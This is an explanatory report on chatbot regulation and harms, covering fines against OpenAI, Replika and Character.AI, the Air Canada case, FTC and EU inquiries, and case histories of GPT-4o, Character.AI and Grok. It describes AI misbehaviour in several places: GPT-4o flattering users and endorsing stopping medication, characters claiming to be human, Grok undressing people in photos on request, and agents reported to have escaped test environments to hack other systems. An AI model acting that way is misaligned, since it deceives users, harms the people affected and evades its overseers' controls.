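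Character.AI received a much smaller penalty on 3 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to November 2024, 20 months earlier. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the company gave users too little information, assessed privacy risks late and had weak protections for minors. It fixed some of these problems during the investigation. The Garante then ordered it to improve its age checks, make minors' accounts private by default and report back within 120 days.

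The fine was worth about $180,500, according to PYMNTS. That is less than the cost of even the simplest audit of a leading AI developer, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $300,000 or more.

South Korea's privacy regulator had fined OpenAI even less, 3.6 million won, in July 2023 for failing to report the March leak in time. The table compares the four penalties.

| Company and regulator | Date | Main breach | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Change that followed |
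|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, South Korea | July 2023 | Late report of the leak | 3.6 million won (under €3,000) | Imposed; no court challenge known | None documented |
| OpenAI, Italy | November 2024 | Training without an identified legal basis, poor information, no age checks, leak not reported to the Garante, inadequate campaign | €15 million | Annulled in March 2026; no appeal known | None traceable to the fine; notices, opt-out and age question after the 2023 ban |
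| Luka (Replika), Italy | April 2025 | No clear legal basis, poor information, no age checks | €5 million | Challenged in court; no ruling known | Weak age checks after the 2023 block; result of the 2025 order unknown |
| Character Technologies, Italy | July 2026 | Poor information, late risk assessment, weak protection of minors | €158,000 | Imposed; no court challenge known | Some fixes during the inquiry; result of the new order unknown |

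The regulators imposed all four penalties under data protection law. The Italian cases address some of the conditions in which chatbots harm children, especially the lack of age checks. None of the four penalties was for a chatbot giving false medical advice, inventing a court decision or encouraging an adult to harm himself.

### Research on the effect of fines

There is little direct research on whether data protection fines change how companies behave, but researchers have found it easier to measure how investors react. In *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (2021), Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues compared share prices after 25 announcements of fines against listed companies, most of them European, with the prices they would have expected from the movement of the market. The shares lost about 1% on average within three days, and in almost every case the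 company's market value fell by far more than the fine.

This suggests that a small fine can be expensive if it damages a company's reputation. But the study did not examine whether the companies handled data more carefully afterward. The result is also hard to apply to chatbots, because OpenAI, Luka and Character Technologies had no publicly traded shares when the Garante fined them, so their managers did not face an immediate fall in the share price.

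The 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, which Braithwaite cites, covers behaviour more directly. The researchers pooled studies of legal and administrative measures against corporate offences and found that a mixture of measures was more likely to reduce offending than any one alone. Regular inspections combined with advice or education also looked promising in their review. These findings fit the Italian record, in which a block, a list of conditions and later tests did more than a fine. But the review covers many kinds of corporate crime and predates modern chatbots.

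Researchers could test Replika's age checks before and after a fine, as they could test chatbots' replies before and after the new state laws. They would still have to separate the fine's effect from that of the compliance order that came with it.

The record on fines in general gives companies some reason to expect that they will not pay. PPC Land cites an estimate that European regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and that courts have annulled or companies are contesting nearly 40% of that amount. Only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The privacy group noyb says that Ireland has collected 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies.

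These figures make enforcement look somewhat weaker than it is. Many complaints that regulators handle don't justify a fine, and companies may eventually pay some of the contested fines. Regulators also collect smaller sums fairly often. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) reports that the regulator collected more than €37 million in fines in 2025, across every sector it supervises. The difficulty is greatest with the large fines meant to deter large companies. Days before the ruling on OpenAI, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed the company's fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

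### Air Canada and the correct answer elsewhere

Courts and tribunals can also order companies to pay damages for a chatbot's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a company can defend itself by pointing to accurate information elsewhere on its website.

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It linked to a page stating the actual rule, that the airline would not reduce the fare after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and applied after travelling, and Air Canada refused.

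The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. It also denied liability for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another wasn't. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

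The decision is relevant to chatbot warnings because companies often put accurate information outside the answer, such as on a help page or in a system card. It suggests that users don't have to check a company's statements against one another. But it is not binding on other courts, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether a clear disclaimer beside the answer would have protected the airline. Air Canada also gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

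The Garante took a similar position on disclaimers. OpenAI told it that notices and a pop-up window had warned users since ChatGPT's release not to treat the chatbot as an accurate source. The regulator accepted that such warnings help people avoid misreading an answer, but wrote in its decision that they don't release a company from its duty to work towards accuracy. This part of the case went to Ireland, so neither the Garante nor the Court of Rome decided whether OpenAI had met this duty.

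### Pending inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had issued subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). As of early December, it was still gathering evidence and had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

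The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order first and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Early cases are therefore more likely to end in required changes than in large fines.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December 2026, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. The Commission had not announced either investigation by that date. It also faces a legal obstacle, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

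The American inquiry is more likely to affect ordinary chatbot users, since the FTC can examine whether a company's public statements about safety misled them. The European plans concern the companies' security during testing and could lead to the first AI Act fines for general-purpose models without changing how a chatbot responds to someone in distress.

### Delay, proof and the ability to pay

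The Italian cases support fast orders more than fines. OpenAI changed ChatGPT four weeks after the ban, but three years later there was still no final penalty. By then OpenAI had replaced the models the Garante first examined. A fine that late penalizes a company for a product it has largely replaced, unless the newer models have the same fault.

Orders also have a firmer legal position after the ruling on ChatGPT. The Tribunale di Roma noted that a national regulator can take urgent provisional measures to protect people even when another country's authority leads the case. The Garante could therefore block a dangerous chatbot in Italy, at least temporarily, although it might have to leave any fine to the Irish regulator.

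Another advantage of the Italian approach is that the regulator has less to prove. The Garante mentioned reports linking Replika to self-harm, but it did not have to prove that the chatbot had caused any of those cases. It only had to show that Luka had promised to exclude minors and had no way of doing so. Regulators who had to prove that a chatbot caused a death would face the same uncertainty as in the Belgian case and would need much more time. The disadvantage is that a company can comply with such duties without making its chatbot's replies any safer.

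Fines are badly suited to both large and small companies. A large developer can pay €15 million and litigate for several years. A small app maker may have little money and no assets in Europe, so a regulator may never collect. In 2025 the Garante ordered a company in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing Italians' data through Clothoff, an app that creates fake nude images. Such an order threatens the company's access to users, which may matter more to it than a foreign fine. The same year the Garante restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which Cross-Border Data Forum describes as effectively shut out of the Italian market.

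But a ban also takes the product away from everyone who benefits from it. That was tolerable for ChatGPT in March 2023, when it was four months old, but would be much less tolerable now. For a large general chatbot, a regulator could instead suspend one feature, such as memory for teenagers, until the company passes a test.

Regulators also need to check that companies follow their orders. The Garante accepted Luka's plans for Replika in 2023, and two years later the regulator's staff could get past the age check with a private browser window. The Garante could have found this fault within days of Replika's return by trying to register as a child.

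Companies negotiate partly because they fear the consequences of refusing. OpenAI and Luka made their changes in 2023, when nobody knew whether a large fine on a chatbot company would survive in court. The next company can read the ruling on ChatGPT, and its lawyers may advise it to accept the temporary ban, make the cheapest changes and contest everything else.

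## Case histories: GPT-4o, Character.AI and Grok

Regulators' decisions record what a company did wrong but seldom explain how its managers came to allow it. More of that history is public for three products: a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, the companion service Character.AI, and Grok, the chatbot on X. For each, this section covers what the company had assessed, what testing showed, what outsiders could check, what the company told users, and what made the product change.

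### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users soon posted examples, including one in which the chatbot congratulated someone for stopping psychiatric medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

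On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

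Invented figures show how giving user approval more weight could favor flattery. Suppose a candid reply earns 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply earns 0.5 and 0.9. The candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58 if approval makes up a fifth of the total, but the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60 if it makes up half. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

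OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and a small number of real users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured flattery. However, some of the staff who spend time talking with each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

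The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether people liked the replies, and the new training signal rewarded the same thing. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. Adding more users would have made the favourable result look more certain without making the trial any better at detecting flattery.

OpenAI's managers released the update because its numbers were good, despite a few testers' unease. OpenAI now calls that the wrong decision. The decision was hard because the testers complained about tone and style but did not name flattery, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its August 2024 system card for the model described early testers who wrote to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. Eight months later,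 OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was still not part of its pre-release checks, a gap that a risk management framework is supposed to close.

OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. Outsiders could talk to the new model for a few days, but they could not see the trial results or the testers' comments.

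By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. No regulator, auditor or court appears to have been involved. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results are good, and to explain known limitations when it announces smaller updates. These promises directly address what went wrong, but outsiders cannot check how managers respond the next time testers raise concerns.

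### The Raine lawsuit and long conversations

Adam Raine, who was 16, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released that update. He had been using earlier versions of GPT-4o. His parents' lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, alleges that "heightened sycophancy" was a design feature of ChatGPT and contributed to his suicide. It also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while his conversations continued. If the last allegation is true, OpenAI's system detected the danger, but the company had no effective procedure for responding to it.

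On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a statement about users in distress that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its safeguards. A company's testers could find this problem if they talked to the model for long enough, but even the newer tests with simulated patients often stop after 12 or 20 turns.

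OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. In its November 2025 reply to the court, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. It also argued that he had broken the terms of use, which bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It cited the terms' warning against treating ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth.

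The figure of 100 referrals partly supports both sides. It suggests that the safeguard worked in many individual replies, which is relevant to whether OpenAI ignored the danger. It also suggests that repeating a referral does little for a boy who has already disregarded it dozens of times. A company that measured only how often its chatbot mentions a hotline would have counted these conversations as successes.

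The terms of use may or may not help OpenAI in court, but they protected a 16-year-old only weakly because ChatGPT did not verify users' ages.

### Character.AI's notice and the deaths of two children

Character.AI lets people talk with characters that other users have designed, from historical figures to imaginary therapists. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. *The New York Times* reported that a message above every chat reminded users that everything the characters said was made up, and that Setzer knew he was not talking to a person.

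This warning was better than most because it was true, brief and on the screen throughout. It could do little for someone who already knew what it said. Researchers raise the same problem with reminders that a chatbot is not human.

Some characters also contradict such notices. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that when she asked one on 2 November 2026 whether it was human, it replied "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" Five days later a character called Oscar Wilde told her it was "quite human". An adult will probably take this as part of the act, but a lonely child who has spent months talking to one character may find it harder to trust a short notice over the character.

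Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She alleged that the company had knowingly offered children a dangerous product and that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship. In September 2025 another family sued over the November 2023 death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado. Other parents sued over harm to children who survived.

Very little is publicly known about what Character.AI assessed before it let teenagers use the service. In October 2024 it said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy within the previous six months, well over a year after it opened to the public. The Garante later found that the company had also been late to assess privacy risks.

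Outsiders could test Character.AI's characters by opening an account. In 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults pose as children in 50 hours of conversation and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups wanted tighter restrictions and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so the rate deserves some caution. But the company could have run the same test cheaply.

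### Settlements and the ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI announced changes on the day Garcia sued, including a pop-up directing users to a crisis line when they wrote about self-harm, a notice after an hour of use and a revised disclaimer. A year later, on 29 October 2025, it announced a much larger change. It would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and would limit them to two hours a day until then.

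Before that decision, families had sued the company in several states, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it in September. The day before, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. None of these pressures was a fine, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered most.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. The settlements spared the families from having to spend years proving that a chatbot caused a death, but no court decided that question in their cases. The parties did not disclose the terms, so other companies can't tell how much the settlements cost.

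Kentucky sued the company the same month. Phillips reports that the state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, accused it of subjecting children to an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment" without effective safety measures. The allegation is unproven, but the company's late hiring of senior safety staff makes it somewhat plausible.

### What a fine can do to an insolvent company

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). It sought Chapter 11 protection, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises how its debts are handled. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales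 Auction* (December 2026).

Suppose lenders and bankruptcy costs take $12 million of that price, and everyone else, including injured families, has claims of $100 million. They would share the remaining $20 million and get 20 cents for each dollar owed. If a state adds a $10 million fine that ranks equally with those claims, everyone gets about 18 cents. The state collects about $1.8 million, all of it from the other creditors. The shareholders pay nothing, because they had already lost their investment. If the fine instead ranks behind the other claims, as American law generally provides in a liquidation, the state collects nothing.

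These figures are invented, but the problem is general. In Becker's model, a larger fine can make up for a smaller chance of conviction, but only until the fine exceeds what the company owns. A company worth $32 million would lose the same amount whether it was fined $32 million or $300 million, and a company close to failure may take more risks with its users because it has little left to lose.

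Orders are more useful at this stage. American bankruptcy law generally lets regulators continue their cases and enforce orders about a company's conduct, though they have to join the other creditors to collect money. A sale also gives regulators something to bargain over. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) describes an objection to the transfer of people's conversations. The company now says the buyer will receive users' data with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. It is unclear whether the objection led to that exception. Keeping teenagers' conversations from a new owner probably helps them more than a monetary claim that pays a few cents on the dollar.

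The Garante's decision of 3 July gave the company 120 days to report on its age checks. If that period ran from the date of the decision, it ended on 31 October, when the company was already in bankruptcy. The buyer and the Garante will need to agree on who is responsible for those checks.

### How researchers counted Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Anyone could reply to a post on X, mention Grok's public account and ask it to alter the photograph in the post, and the result would appear in public. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine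 days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Three groups used AI models to sort the images and measured how many were sexualised. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports the results from one of them, the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

| Who counted | Images examined | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | None |
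| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children | About 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

The totals differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The newspaper counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children, and included anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear. None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent, because a classifier can't detect consent from a picture.

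The figure of 23,000 images of children is extrapolated from a sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the campaign group's table, which scales the sample up to roughly 4.6 million images. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, so the 101 sampled images of children become about 23,300. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age or what counts as sexual.

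The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle nevertheless writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, since 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the swimwear images may not meet the legal definition. AI Forensics checked its own images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, a few of whom appeared to be under five years old. Vergnolle's argument doesn't need the larger number, because even a handful of such images proves that Grok's safeguards had failed.

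### The risk assessment that left Grok out

Because of X's size, the Digital Services Act requires it to assess the risks its service creates, both every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual reports mentions Grok. In one of them, X calls the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because, it says, its controls were managing it.

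Grok first appeared in November 2023, so the earliest of those reports may predate it, but the later ones do not. Vergnolle found that X and xAI offer Grok in three variants, and argues that each is either part of X's own service or a related system that X had to assess. X could argue for a narrower reading, and the European Commission has not yet ruled on this. If a platform may leave its own chatbot out of the assessment, its yearly auditor could confirm that every listed risk had a control without ever examining the product that caused the harm.

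There appears to be no public record of X or xAI testing before release whether Grok would undress people in images at a stranger's request. A lawsuit that Vergnolle cites alleges that xAI did not install "industry-standard guardrails". She also cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. TechSpot reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material that August, so sexual images were a foreseeable use. Even a brief test for misuse would very likely have included a request to put a stranger in a bikini.

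The Commission had already asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to the official announcement reprinted by IT-Online. That request did not lead to an assessment in time.

Three groups were able to count Grok's images on X within weeks because the images were public. Nobody outside could do the same for Grok's own app and website, where people generated images in private. X had also refused a related request for data. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked X in June 2025 for data to detect accounts that promote undressing tools. The Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to such data, but X sent a standard reply turning the request down.

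### Why warnings could not protect the people pictured

A warning about invented court cases can work because the person who reads it is the person who would be harmed. Grok's users, however, could harm other people. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the chatbot, most of them replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. The figure covers all requests, including harmless questions, but the examples follow the same pattern. In one, a teenager posted a photograph and asked Grok to show her as a ballerina, and men then asked it to put her in a bikini or in sexual poses.

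A notice that Grok can make mistakes would not have helped her, because the harm came from Grok doing what other people asked. X's warning was instead for the people making such requests. TechSpot quotes an X spokesperson as saying that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. This threat may have discouraged some users, but it did not stop Grok from complying with those who still asked.

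The people pictured could have protected themselves only by never posting a photograph. Afterwards, they could report the image if they found it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still available on X on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, the image could remain at its direct web address.

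Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) describe the same burden on a larger scale in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 to sexual deepfakes, though they found manipulated images still online for only eight. Few people could run such a search themselves. The researchers also point out that European law sets no fixed deadline for removing these images, whereas American and British rules now give platforms 48 hours.

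### What made X change Grok

The first admission came in early January, when a post on Grok's account referred to "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot writes that account's posts, so this one is doubtful evidence of what the company knew.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026). Three days later, X limited image generation on its platform to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images, but paying users could still undress people in images, as Futurism points out. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X had said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

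Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had changed only the public account, and Grok's app and website continued to produce sexual images. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

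The fix therefore covered roughly what journalists and regulators could see. The company faced many pressures in the same ten days, so nobody can say which one made it act. The restriction to paying users came before either Ofcom or the Commission opened a formal investigation, and the broader restriction came within days of two national blocks.

### Where the Grok investigations stand

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. It is investigating whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether X sent it a risk report before deploying Grok, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the outcome as open and argues that if regulators can't enforce the law on images of child abuse, where illegality is least in doubt, they will hardly manage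 to enforce it on disinformation or addictive design. That seems a little too strong, because a slow case may still end in a large penalty. X does not appear to have replied publicly to her analysis.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue check marks and withholding data from researchers. X has asked an EU court to annul that fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A fine over Grok would probably meet the same resistance.

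Ofcom's power to investigate Grok depends partly on where people use it. British law covers images that people share on X, but it generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot creates in private without searching the web. The exception is pornographic images, which the company must keep children from seeing. In February, Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service. That month it also announced tests of Grok on X, using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert.

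Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports that the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X under certain conditions, a fault unrelated to the reports that prompted the investigation. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, so Ofcom dropped that part of the case for now without making a finding or imposing a fine. After nine months, Ofcom had not reached a decision on the undressing images. It hoped to publish another update before the end of 2026, and it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

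Privacy regulators are instead asking whether the companies had any right to process people's photographs in this way. The Irish and British authorities had opened investigations by May 2026, and the Italian authority had issued a warning, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Data protection law suits the people pictured better than rules about users do, because it covers anyone whose data a company processes, including people who never used the product.

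The EU has also added a ban on "nudification" systems to the AI Act, and the ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers systems built to make sexual images without consent and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this. The second part matters more for a general chatbot like Grok. A company that has to defend its measures as reasonable will want records of testing, so the ban could encourage red teaming even though it doesn't mention the practice.

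### Which tool acted first

| Case | What first changed the product | First known step by a regulator | Fine by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | User feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring, within about three days | None | None |
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Italian investigation, November 2024 | €158,000, under privacy law |
| Grok's images | Public outcry and early questions from regulators, January 2026 | Ofcom's contact with X, 5 January 2026 | None |

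Testing came closest to preventing harm in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI's testers noticed a possible problem before release but had no power to stop it. No other tool gave such early warning in any of the three cases, and there is no public evidence that frameworks, red teaming or audits produced any warning at Character.AI or X. Fines came last, if at all. How quickly a company acted also depended on what it stood to lose. OpenAI could restore its previous model in a day and lose little, while Character.AI took a year to give up open-ended conversations with teenagers, which were part of its business.

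These cases don't prove that the four tools rarely work, because we know about them only because something went wrong in public. Suppose that testing stopped 95 of 100 dangerous releases. Journalists would write about the other five, and a reader who studied three of those would conclude that testing always fails. The fear of fines could also have effects that the public doesn't see. X knew in January that Ofcom could fine it up to a tenth of its revenue, which may have made its lawyers act faster even though no fine followed.

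The cases also can't show how common such harms are, or whether any of the deaths would have happened without a chatbot. Researchers could learn much more from a full list of a company's planned releases, including testers' objections and which releases managers delayed or cancelled, but no major developer publishes one.
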